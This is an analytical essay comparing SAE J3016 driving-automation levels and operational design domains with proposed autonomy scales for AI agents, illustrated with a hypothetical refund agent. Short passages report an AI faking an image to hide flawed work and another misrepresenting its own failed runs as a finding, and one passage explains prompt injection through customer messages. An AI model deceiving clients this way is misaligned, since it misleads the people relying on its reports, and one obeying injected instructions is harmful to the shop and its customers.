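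According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), military planners had misread Sheridan. He meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine interact at a given moment in a mission. Planners treated them as a development roadmap, with each level a harder milestone than the last.

The task force also objected that a vehicle does not have a single level of autonomy. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and the way people and the vehicle share each function can change during the mission. A drone might follow its route automatically while one person points its camera and another replans the mission.

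Its third complaint was that engineers who aim for a level concentrate on what the computer can do and neglect the displays and tools that let operators check it. The resulting systems, it argued, work in expected conditions but need extra staff in others. The Defense Science Board reports that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol of drones. It attributes that figure to demand, which had grown from an expected 20 continuous patrols to 85, more than the system was designed for. The figure shows how much labour an "unmanned" system can need, but it is weak evidence against the levels themselves.

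Instead of levels, the task force proposed that reviewers examine three things about each design: which functions the computer performs for the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander; how that changes between the start, middle and end of a mission; and how the design handles five trade-offs, such as whether a system that performs best in familiar situations can still adapt to a surprise. This describes a system more fully than a number does, but it is a design review, so an insurer could not use it to sort several hundred products.

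### Two meanings of autonomy

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took up the task force's advice a year later. The two documents are not independent, since the task force had relied on earlier work by David Woods, one of the article's four authors. But the article explains more clearly why one scale is not enough.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that autonomy has two ordinary meanings: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers could do more without help than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so costly. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust. A single autonomy level cannot distinguish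 a weak machine given a lot of freedom from a capable machine given little.

Zheng and colleagues largely answer this objection by using separate scales of numbered levels for capability and allowed autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also try to avoid a single number by using four-part profiles. The objection therefore counts more against using a single scale than against using levels in general.

Bradshaw and colleagues' second argument is against what they call the substitution myth, the belief that a designer can give part of a job to a machine and leave the rest unchanged. Adding more scales does not answer this argument. Before the shop had an agent, its staff read and answered complaints. Now they check the refunds the agent proposes, which requires knowing what it read and why it chose each amount. This work is new, so no division of the old job would have included it. Bradshaw and colleagues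 add that good teamwork also involves members supporting each other's work, which a list of separate duties leaves out.

Bradshaw and colleagues also conclude that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. A thermostat needs no supervision in a house, but the same device would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Khlaaf demands an operating envelope for a similar reason.

### The same objections to J3016

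The task force's report and Bradshaw and colleagues' article predate J3016. In 2020, two social researchers who had spent three years interviewing developers of self-driving cars applied the criticism directly to J3016.

They argued that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes Level 5 look like the natural goal. In their view, this leads developers to favour sensors and computing power, although road infrastructure, digital maps and communication between vehicles might bring larger benefits. They also considered Level 5 meaningless, because every real system works within constraints. Even John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2018 that he was not sure the industry would ever reach it.

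They illustrated their complaint about context with two Level 4 systems, Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles that run on dedicated infrastructure at Heathrow Airport. The two have little in common except the level. Context also matters for trains. London's Victoria line has operated automatically since 1968 because its designers could control almost everything that happens on the track. The operating domain did much to make that automation possible, and a level doesn't show how.

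The researchers also argued that J3016 treats driving as a known task and classifies only how much of it the machine does. That framing does not easily cover arrangements in which people, vehicles and roads cooperate, or in which automation changes what a journey involves.

They misapplied the standard on one point, holding that a test car with a safety driver could be no higher than Level 3. J3016 classifies the car by what its developers designed it to do. Their underlying worry still holds, because a cyclist beside the prototype has more reason to care whether somebody must be watching the road today than about the developers' plans.

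### How much of this the standard deserves

SAE International's first defence is its disclaimer that the level numbers are only labels. It also classifies features rather than whole vehicles, so the committee already accepts the objection that one vehicle can be at several levels.

The committee cannot blame careless readers for all the remaining confusion, though, because SAE International's *J3016* (2021) lists usefulness to the media and in public discourse among its guiding principles. *Talking about automated vehicles* describes how the conversation spread from engineers to lawyers, insurers, planners and the public, and how some of the meaning was lost along the way. Even specialists get the levels wrong. In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023) write that a Level 4 vehicle can drive unsupervised "under all conditions", which would make it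 Level 5, then a few lines later restrict it to "proper settings". They also place the main division between Levels 3 and 4, while J3016 places it between Levels 2 and 3.

A better defence is that people need a common shorthand, even an imperfect one. In a 2021 interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, an SAE magazine, a defender of J3016 called it a convention that "could be other than it is", and added that its critics could not argue as they do without its language. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, likewise credits it with giving engineers common terms and later with recognising the human roles. SAE is hardly a neutral judge of its own standard, but the critics' work supports the claim, since they use the levels to explain what is wrong with them. Drivers on a motorway also need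 to know whether to watch the road, and a description of five design trade-offs would not tell them quickly.

The criticisms therefore land in different places:

| Criticism | Against J3016 itself | Against its popular use |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numbers suggest progress | Partly fair: SAE disclaims this but chose rising numbers | Fair |
| A vehicle has no single level | Unfair: the levels apply to features | Fair when people speak of a "Level 4 car" |
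| A level hides the context | Partly fair: most features need an ODD too, but the number omits it | Fair, because people usually drop the ODD |
| Shared work becomes a fixed division | Fair: the division of work is what the levels define | Fair |
| Levels do not help designers | Mostly unfair: SAE offers a vocabulary and no design method | Fair when companies use levels as a roadmap |

The context problem is the easiest to reduce. A standards reseller lists an edition of J3016, dated September 2026, in which SAE International has rewritten the short descriptions of the levels. Levels 3 and 4 are now both described as "automated driving under defined conditions" and differ in whether a human may have to drive. These descriptions make it clear that conditions apply but don't specify them.

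The fixed division is harder to repair, because removing it would leave no levels. It is tolerable for cars, because something has to steer and brake at every moment and it matters a great deal who is responsible. Agent designers cannot assume that an agent's work has a similar core task. Numbering their scales in the same way also invites customers to treat the highest level as the best product.

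### Categories built around the person in the car

Some critics would keep categories and change what they describe. Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz of Mobileye, a company that supplies driver-assistance systems, proposed sorting products by whether the driver's hands must be on the wheel and eyes on the road. Koopman (2021), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed four "modes" on similar lines. The two schemes correspond roughly like this:

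| The person's position | Mobileye | Koopman |
|---|---|---|
| Drives, with some help | Hands on, eyes on | Assistive |
| Watches the road while the car steers | Hands off, eyes on | Supervised |
| May look away | Hands off, eyes off | Automated |
| Is not needed as a driver | No driver | Autonomous |

These categories are easier for a buyer to apply than J3016's because they start from what the buyer has to do. They don't specify the operating domain, so the same product could require the driver's eyes on the road in town but not on the motorway. They also form a sequence, so readers may rank them as they rank the levels.

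Koopman did not mean to replace J3016. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, a version of his proposal for an industry-backed education campaign, recommends the modes for public discussion and leaves the levels to engineers. The change in wording between versions shows how persistent the habit of ranking the levels is. An earlier version, PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, warned that higher SAE levels are not a linear progression and not necessarily safer. The later guide says only that higher numbers indicate "more capable" technology.

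*Driving Automation Definitions* goes further by classifying trips separately from vehicles and features. It distinguishes trips on which a person may have to drive for safety from trips on which a person may have to drive only to reach the destination. The same distinction would help the shop decide whether an agent needs someone on call. If the payment service fails, two agents might both ask for help, but one might need an employee at once to prevent a duplicate refund, while the other can hold the order safely until somebody has time to finish it.

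### ALFUS

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to keep the context in the score. In 2003 it began work with other agencies and companies on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS, a framework for military and rescue robots as well as civilian ones. ALFUS rates a system on three axes:

- Mission complexity covers matters such as the number of subtasks, the decisions they require and how far the system must coordinate with others.
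- Environmental complexity covers the terrain, obstacles, weather and communications.
- Human independence reflects how much of an operator's time and effort the system needs.

A robot that crosses an empty car park unaided is as independent as one that crosses a collapsed building unaided, but the second scores higher on environment. Assessors can score the subtasks separately and combine the results, which also addresses the Defense Science Board's point that a system may divide some functions between human and machine differently from others.

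ALFUS also provides for a summary level from 0 to 10, which is a weakness because any such summary puts systems back on a single scale. If one robot scores 9 for mission, 2 for environment and 4 for independence, and another scores 3, 6 and 6, both average 5 with equal weights, although the first does a complicated job in easy surroundings under close direction and the second does a simple job in harder surroundings with less help. The three scores are more informative than their average, for the same reason that Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions were more informative than ten levels.

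Two of the axes would carry over to software agents fairly directly. The environmental axis would need to cover unreliable payment services and emails containing hostile instructions instead of terrain and weather, which matter little to the shop's agent.

### Measuring the length of tasks

Another option for AI is to measure agents instead of classifying them. *Defining AI Agents* sorts existing tests under five separate dimensions: autonomy, interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. The tests mostly produce continuous scores, which avoids disputes about where one level ends and the next begins.

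The best-known continuous measure is the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It expresses an agent's ability as the length of task that the agent can complete, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In the original version, from March 2025, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a few seconds of human work to around 30 hours. It timed people on them, ran each model on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the model's successes and failures:

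P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.7, the model would succeed on about 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Those values are close to METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, which had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all of the tasks, and few long ones remained to test it on. This problem gets worse as models improve, until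 somebody writes and times longer tasks.

The time horizon avoids several faults that critics find in levels. It has no arbitrary steps and no final level, and new evidence can contradict it, whereas J3016 assigns a level by design intent. However, it measures only capability. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, it covers self-sufficiency but not self-directedness.

A shop deploying an agent would learn little from the curve about how to supervise it. Suppose that an ordinary refund takes an employee two minutes and that refunds behave like METR's tasks, which nobody has shown. The model in the example above would then succeed about 97% of the time, leaving around 30 failures in a thousand refunds. The curve does not distinguish a delayed reply from a customer paid four times. It also does not show which refunds to check, who should check them or whether they could be reversed.

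Other averages also ignore how serious an error is. One index in *Defining AI Agents* gives an agent 1 point each time it makes the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for each misuse and 0.5 each time it ignores a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with eight good choices, one misuse and one missed opportunity scores 0.65. The score is the same whether the misuse wasted a search or deleted a customer record.

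METR's horizon also leaves out the conditions of use. METR's tasks are self-contained and have results it can score, whereas a customer may give the shop's agent false information or change the request halfway through. The horizon would stay the same if the shop extended the agent from domestic to foreign orders, raised its refund limit to $1,000 or gave it access to the payroll system, because none of these would change the model METR tested.

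## Does an agent have one task that can be divided?

A driving-automation level describes how a person and a vehicle share the driving, but METR's time horizon doesn't measure how people share work with an agent. A level can describe this only if everyone agrees on what the work includes. Car makers agree because the dynamic driving task is much the same for every vehicle on every road. An agent's task is defined by its owner, and describing the task differently can change the agent's level.

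### Why driving divides neatly

SAE International's definition of the driving task includes six subtasks "without limitation", so the list is technically open, but in practice little could be added to it. A road vehicle can change direction and speed, and someone or something has to watch for what is ahead. Those three parts are enough to separate Levels 0, 1 and 2 from each other and from the higher levels.

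The driving task also has the same parts when the job is small. SAE International recognises "maneuver-based" features, which handle a single operation. A Level 1 parking feature steers into a parallel space while the driver works the pedals. A Level 2 version controls both steering and speed under the driver's supervision, and a Level 3 overtaking feature also monitors the traffic by itself. A parking feature does much less than a driverless taxi, but both involve steering, braking and watching for pedestrians, so a manufacturer can ask the same questions about each.

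Leaving out strategic decisions made the driving task easier to divide, because the rest is operating a vehicle in traffic while it is moving or about to move.

### The choices an agent makes

Strategic decisions are a large part of what people want from agents. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes an open-ended request to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The newsletter's author told the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take at most 20 minutes of the author's time each month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments are funding or designing, before the projects go out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and drew up a marketing plan and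 prices.

The author supplied a purpose and two limits. The model chose the business, the customers, the sources and the price, so in J3016's terms it chose the destination and the route. A level modelled on driving would cover only the later steps, such as opening the agendas and writing up their contents. Somebody deciding how closely to watch this agent would care more about the earlier choices.

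An agent that chooses between a newsletter and an online shop is also choosing which tools it will need, whom it will contact and what could go wrong. A taxi, by contrast, drives in much the same way whichever address it picks. This difference weakens one possible defence of the levels. Under J3016, a taxi fleet can automate its choice of destinations, within purposes that a dispatcher sets, without affecting the level, so a defender could argue that an agent's level need not depend on its choice of business.

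Strategy and tactics are also harder to tell apart for an agent than for a car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a form of planning with the same three layers that J3016 takes from Michon: a strategic layer for broad goals, a tactical layer for intermediate subgoals and an operational layer for specific actions. In driving, changing lanes is a tactical decision. An agent's intermediate subgoal could be to find 200 potential customers and write to all of them, which many owners would consider strategic. The J3016 committee warns that the three words may mean different things in other contexts.

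Agents may also decide when their work is good enough to stop, and J3016 has no subtask for that judgement. A drive ends when the car reaches the address, but a research report has no such endpoint. In the example by Feng and colleagues, the L5 agent revises its questions as it reads and rewrites the report several times before judging it ready to hand over. The L1 agent leaves the whole plan to its user, including the decision to stop.

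### Agents with a narrow, repeated job

This objection is weaker for agents that do one job repeatedly. In ExxonMobil's system for reviewing oilfield reports, which Zheng and colleagues describe, the supervising agent follows an established workflow and doesn't decide what is worth investigating. It classifies each engineer's question and passes it to one specialist agent, such as one that searches operating procedures or one that calculates equipment sizes.

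ExxonMobil's data-repair system has more freedom, but its work still has recognisable steps: finding the gap, diagnosing the cause and running the repair. The company could record who performs each step, much as J3016 does for steering and braking. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A1 to A3, where an agent only carries out a supervised workflow.

Some agents therefore do have one task that can be divided, but two systems at one company do not show how common such agents are. The list of steps would also be ExxonMobil's own. A level such as "the agent diagnoses and a person approves the repair" would be useful to another data team but not to the online shop, whereas a driving level means the same for a lorry as for a hatchback. Narrow agents could have levels, but each kind of job would need its own list, and nobody could compare level numbers across jobs.

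### One refund agent, two levels

The shop's agent is narrow enough to be a fair test of the driving levels. Suppose it freezes the order and alerts staff when the payment service fails. It handles only domestic orders, and refunds above $100 still need approval. The table below applies J3016's questions to this agent twice, changing only the description of its task.

| Question, adapted from J3016 | "Refund delivered orders under $50" | "Run customer service" |
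|---|---|---|
| Does the agent perform part of the task on a sustained basis? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it both decide what a customer is owed and pay it? | Yes | Yes, for refunds of up to $100 |
| Must staff supervise it during normal operation? | No, because all these refunds are below the approval limit | Yes, because staff have to watch for problems it cannot recognise |
| Does it rely on staff to make things safe after a failure? | No, because it freezes the order | Not needed |
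| Is its scope limited? | Yes, to domestic orders | Not needed |
| Result | Level 4 | Level 2 |

Running customer service includes noticing that nine people have complained about the same kettle, and deciding when to bend the returns policy for a loyal customer. The agent handles one conversation at a time, so it cannot recognise a faulty batch. An employee has to watch for that, as a driver using Level 2 automation watches for debris. Requiring approval for payments above $100 would not alone put the agent at Level 2. The agent requests approval and then makes the payment itself, which is closer to remote assistance.

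The shop could raise the level further by rewriting the task as "refund domestic delivered orders under $50". The restriction to domestic orders would then be part of the task, no limit on scope would remain, and the same software would be at Level 5. A car maker cannot do this because J3016 fixes the task. A car designed for low speeds in one city centre has a limited domain, so it stays at Level 4 however its maker describes the job. Eliot had a similar worry about narrowly drawn legal subdomains.

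### The same agent on the other scales

Scales designed for agents might avoid this problem, since they don't rely on the driving task. None of their designers rated a refund agent, so the placements below are a matter of judgement. In these placements, the user is the shop's staff.

| Scale | "Refund delivered orders under $50" | "Run customer service" | What the level depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
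| J3016's questions | 4 | 2 | Who performs each part of the task |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.4 | A.3 | How much the agent does without the principal's input |
| Feng and colleagues | L5 | L4 | The role left to the user |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | A3 | A3 | What the shop permits |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C3 | C3 | What the agent can do |

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the agent performs every part of the narrow task in ordinary circumstances, which fits A.4. When the task is customer service, the agent still performs most of it but needs staff for critical decisions such as large refunds, which fits A.3. The level drops less than it does under J3016 because A.3 doesn't depend on whether somebody must watch for problems the agent misses.

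Feng and colleagues' scale gives the highest result. Staff don't approve refunds under $50 and can only read the log or switch the agent off, so they are observers. A small refund program is therefore at the same level as The AI Scientist, an agent that conducts research. The wider job is lower, at L4, because staff approve refunds above $100.

Only Zheng and colleagues' two ratings stay the same, because neither the shop's permissions nor the agent's abilities have changed. The agent is at C3 because it completes tasks that people define, and A3 is allowed because the refund limit contains the damage from a mistake. But A3 also requires somebody to monitor the results. If the staff never looked at small refunds, the agent would in effect be working at A4, above the ceiling for a C3 agent.

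An authority scale is therefore the safest choice for an organisation that expects to redescribe its agents' jobs. However, A3 covers both jobs, so a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell which one the agent does.

### What a level should apply to

The refund example kept the software fixed. In practice the software changes too, so a reviewer has to decide what exactly receives the level.

A model is too broad a unit to be given a single level. Feng and colleagues put one model with one set of tools at all five of their levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot, at A.2 for autonomy and E.2 for efficacy. But they note that an agent's profile can change while its base model stays the same, if the agent gains tools, memory or better reasoning, or is added to a service with hundreds of millions of users. They leave open the question of when one agent becomes a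 different agent.

A product is also too broad if its customers can adjust it. An L4 agent lets users choose which actions need their approval, so two companies could buy the same product and supervise it differently.

A configuration is more precise. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would cover an agent's model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. Their examples are adding a tool that can edit a database and moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Developers could renew the certificate more quickly after a minor update. Certifying a configuration is close to J3016's practice of classifying a feature. But the shop's agent had one configuration and two driving levels, so a certificate would also have to name the task.

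Another option is to rate each session, or continuous run of the agent. SAE International does something similar with cars, which have one level at a time because their features engage one after another. The shop's agent, however, might work at two levels at once, looking up one order freely while it waits for approval to refund another. A session record would help the shop investigate a complaint, but an insurer needs a rating before the session starts.

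Zeltser's matrix is divided by individual kinds of action. That is the right level of detail for setting permissions, but it can miss the combined effect of several actions. An agent allowed to issue refunds of up to $100 without approval could refund the same customer $90 five times, for a total of $450.

A level makes most sense when it is assigned to a configuration doing a named task, with separate permissions for each kind of action and a limit on their total. Assigning levels this way needs more paperwork than rating a product once, but it would stop a vendor from applying a rating for an easy task to a hard one.

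### Agents that direct other agents

Even a configuration can be hard to specify when an agent creates its own subagents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has its own file storage, windows and login screen.

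Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the coordinating model would be the user of every subagent, because it makes requests of them. If a subagent asked it to approve major changes, that subagent would be at L4, even though no person had seen the approval request. The rating would be correct but would not measure human oversight.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this by rating the whole system, as they did with the data-repair agents. Tellis likewise rated car features in combination, but a car's designers can list the possible combinations in advance. A coordinating agent may decide during the work how many subagents to create and what each should do, so reviewers can only rate the whole system and restrict what the agent may create. Hsu and colleagues list creating further agents as a class of action, which would let a bank prohibit it.

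### Level 5 without a typical driver

A Level 5 car must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could. SAE International reserves the level for such cars partly because only they would meet all the mobility needs of people who cannot drive, as an ordinary car does for a driver. The typical driver is a usable standard because drivers learn roughly the same skill and use it on the same roads. An accountant and an animator both work at a computer, but neither is a typical computer user whom an agent could be expected to match.

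One Useful Thing offers one substitute by defining artificial general intelligence as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. The author judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, which leaves out work with other people and is looser than Level 5, where a car must handle every road that a driver could. A scale by Morris and colleagues, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise, uses percentiles instead. A "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks and an "expert" system the 90th, though somebody still has to choose the tasks and the adults.

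Paid work provides both. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, gives agents 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

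The best rate has risen quickly. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that Manus led with 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Evaluators could test it on only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but even if it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

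These scores depend on the test configuration as well as the model. According to 新智元, a second agent in the July tests played a demanding client and sent work back for correction until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, and the other models up to $50.

A rate near 100% would still not amount to Level 5, because the index doesn't measure what an agent does when it cannot finish a job. A Level 5 car in a white-out pulls over and waits. The Decoder reports that on one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed, so a client who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was done.

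Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models work from five categories, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results against what it expects of its own staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

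Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the set of tasks because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. This fits the pattern at ExxonMobil, where the clearest cases for automation are narrow, repeated tasks.

The November round covered six models, including newer ones from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Work that meets most of an employer's criteria can still fail, because one serious fault is enough for the employer to send it back. The Remote Labor Index counts whole projects, so its 16.1% and Epoch's 65% measure different things.

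Epoch compares agents with its own staff and the Remote Labor Index compares them with freelancers, so the same work could pass one test and fail the other. J3016 avoids choosing between comparison groups by referring to a typically skilled driver. A company calling an agent Level 5 would have to name the job and the people the agent had matched, and a customer would learn more from "as good as our staff at making basic charts" than from the level number.

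## Can an agent's operating conditions be written down and enforced?

A company that has specified an agent's job must also specify the conditions in which the agent can do it. For a car, these conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD). The idea works only if developers can list the relevant conditions beforehand and the system or a person can check them during operation. Cars nearly meet both requirements, although their written ODDs are less exact than people outside the industry might expect.

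### How engineers write a car's domain

J3016 leaves the contents of an ODD mostly open. To fill the gap, Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, drew up a list of conditions for the British Standards Institution (BSI), which published it as PAS 1883. The list informed an international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), also known as ISO 34503. BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to using the ISO standard. The original list and the ISO standard sort conditions into the same three groups:

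| Group | What it covers | Examples from PAS 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and roadworks | Lane width in metres; asphalt or cobblestones; roundabouts with or without signals |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity | Rain in millimetres per hour; daylight above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic and the automated vehicle itself | Density and type of road users; the vehicle's own speed |

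A developer goes down the list, allows or excludes each condition, and adds limits where they apply. One of Khastgir's examples comes from the Capri project, which tested automated vehicles off the road in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The vehicles could share space with pedestrians and animals, and could cross cracked surfaces but not potholes. They could operate in winds of up to 15 metres per second (a near gale) and rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour.

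Some conditions depend on others. A developer might allow a vehicle to drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A simple checklist can't represent such a rule, so Khastgir also shows how to write the domain as sentences.

The Capri example is less precise than it looks. Khastgir requires developers to give wind speed as an average over a stated period, with a gust speed, and to state the period and area over which they measure rain. The Capri limits include none of this. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", without giving a number, and the sentence version omits the depth restriction. Rain can also change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a vehicle may be in heavier rain than the nearest gauge recorded.

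ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, so it names two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain consists of the real conditions where somebody plans to use the vehicle, and the current operational domain consists of the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. If the target domain is wider than the ODD, the developer needs an objective boundary between them and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

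### A written domain for the refund agent

The online shop could write its agent's domain in much the same way. Khlaaf's taxonomy would help the shop find hazards, but the shop also needs conditions with limits. The entries below are invented and build on the permissions the agent already has.

| Condition | What the shop writes | What software can enforce | What only judgement can assess |
|---|---|---|---|
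| Task | Refunds for damaged or wrong items in delivered domestic orders | The order is domestic and delivered | Whether the complaint is only about the item, or also about an injury |
| Users | Customers asking about their own orders | The login matches the order | Whether the account holder is the person writing |
| Languages | English and Spanish | Partly: a language detector can divert most other messages | Whether the agent has understood slang or sarcasm |
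| Data sources | The customer's message, the order record and the returns policy | The agent has no access to anything else | Whether the contents are true and up to date |
| Tools | Read an order, issue a refund, send an email | The program rejects any other request | Whether an email promises something the shop doesn't owe |
| Amounts | Up to $100 per refund and $200 per customer each month | Both limits | Whether the shop owes the customer the money |
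| Volume | Up to 300 conversations a day | The daily limit | Whether a sudden rise comes from a faulty batch or from fraud |
| Model version | The version that the shop tested, with the same instructions | The version number, if the supplier still offers that version | Whether a newer version behaves enough like the old one |

Software can enforce part of every row, mostly what it can check against the shop's own records, such as an address or a price. The last column depends largely on what a message means. Khastgir lets a safety operator monitor the conditions during a vehicle trial, and the shop could similarly have staff read a sample of conversations.

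The language row falls between the two columns. To enforce the language limit, the shop would rely on a detector that is usually a statistical model itself and, like the agent, can make mistakes. It can misidentify the language of a short message or one that mixes two languages.

None of the driving categories of scenery, weather and traffic corresponds to an agent's model version. ISO covers the vehicle's internal condition in an annex, separately from the ODD. The shop would do better to put the model version in the main list, because a supplier could replace the model while the orders, tools and customers stayed the same, and the shop's test results would then apply to a different agent from the one in use.

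*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI systems for marking schoolwork, planning care and predicting financial distress, offers a way to sort such entries. It classifies each constraint by whether someone has written it down (explicit or implicit), whether it allows exceptions (soft or hard), and whether it exists before the task or arises during it (predefined or dynamic). The $100 limit is explicit, hard and predefined. The staff's habit of bending the returns policy for loyal customers is implicit and soft.

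The shop can't program an implicit rule until someone puts it into words, and doing so may expose disagreements. In the financial case, auditors who worked with the AI model found inconsistencies in their assessment criteria and had to refine them. A hard rule may also be impossible to check mechanically. The shop might forbid its agent to promise money the shop doesn't owe, but no simple test will recognise every sentence that amounts to a promise.

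### Permission boundaries and tested domains

Several entries in the shop's table limit what the agent can do, so they form a permission boundary. An ODD instead states the conditions in which the agent should work well. Under J3016, the manufacturer need only have designed the feature for those conditions, but a buyer also needs evidence that it works in them. Khastgir requires developers to demonstrate test procedures for the conditions they list. An ODD backed by such tests states where the developer has shown that the system performs.

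An agent can be inside its permission boundary and outside its tested domain:

| | Inside the tested domain | Outside the tested domain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may act alone | It refunds $40 for a cracked kettle | It refunds $40 for a cracked kettle that scalded a child |
| The agent may not act alone | It proposes a $140 refund, which it has calculated correctly in tests, and waits for staff | It receives a request to refund a foreign order, which the program blocks |

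The scalding complaint passes every automatic check because the order is domestic, the login matches and the amount is small. But the shop has never tested the agent on complaints about injuries, so the agent might send a cheerful refund notice without anyone recording that the kettle is dangerous.

J3016 permits a Level 3 or Level 4 car's driving system to operate only within its ODD. Nothing comparable requires an agent's owner to limit the agent's permissions to what the owner has tested. In ISO's terms, the shop's target domain includes every message a customer might send, and the agent has permission to answer most of them.

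A permission boundary also limits only the size of the loss. With 300 conversations a day and a cap of $100, the agent could mistakenly refund up to $30,000 a day without exceeding either limit. The likely loss could be $50 or $5,000 a day, depending on how often the agent is wrong, which the shop can estimate only from tests in similar conditions.

### What is harder than on the road

Most entries in a car's operational design domain (ODD) are measurements or categories that engineers can check with sensors and maps. Text has no measure equivalent to millimetres of rain per hour. A shop can test its agent on thousands of old complaints and still not know how close a new one is to any of them, because a small change in wording can change what the agent should do.

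Even people who design tests for AI agents struggle to draw the boundary between what an agent should answer and what it should refuse. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a study of how software can restrict AI agents, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the rules behind existing tests. In a test of sales agents, they found two almost identical questions about whether a potential customer was "qualified". The test's designers expected the agent to refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other, and Hong and colleagues could not write a single rule that fitted both.

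The content can also be hostile. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The shop's domain offers little protection because the customer's message is one of the three data sources the agent is supposed to read, so a message can satisfy every condition in the table and still contain an attack.

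Hostile users also weaken the evidence from ordinary tests. A car maker can look up how often it rains in a city, and publishing a limit on the rain its cars can handle won't make it rain more. But people who want undeserved refunds have a reason to look for complaints that the shop never tested. Even if the agent handled 99% of last year's messages correctly, its error rate could rise well above 1% once somebody found and shared a wording that gets an undeserved refund.

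Agents also change their own operating conditions. A car can affect the traffic around it, but driving doesn't alter the road layout or the weather. Because each tool result becomes part of the model's input, an agent's early mistake can affect every later step. The changes may also outlast a single conversation. If the shop's agent notes on an order that the customer is entitled to a replacement, it may later read that note as an established fact. Generous refunds may raise the volume of claims above anything the shop tested.

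### What is easier than on the road

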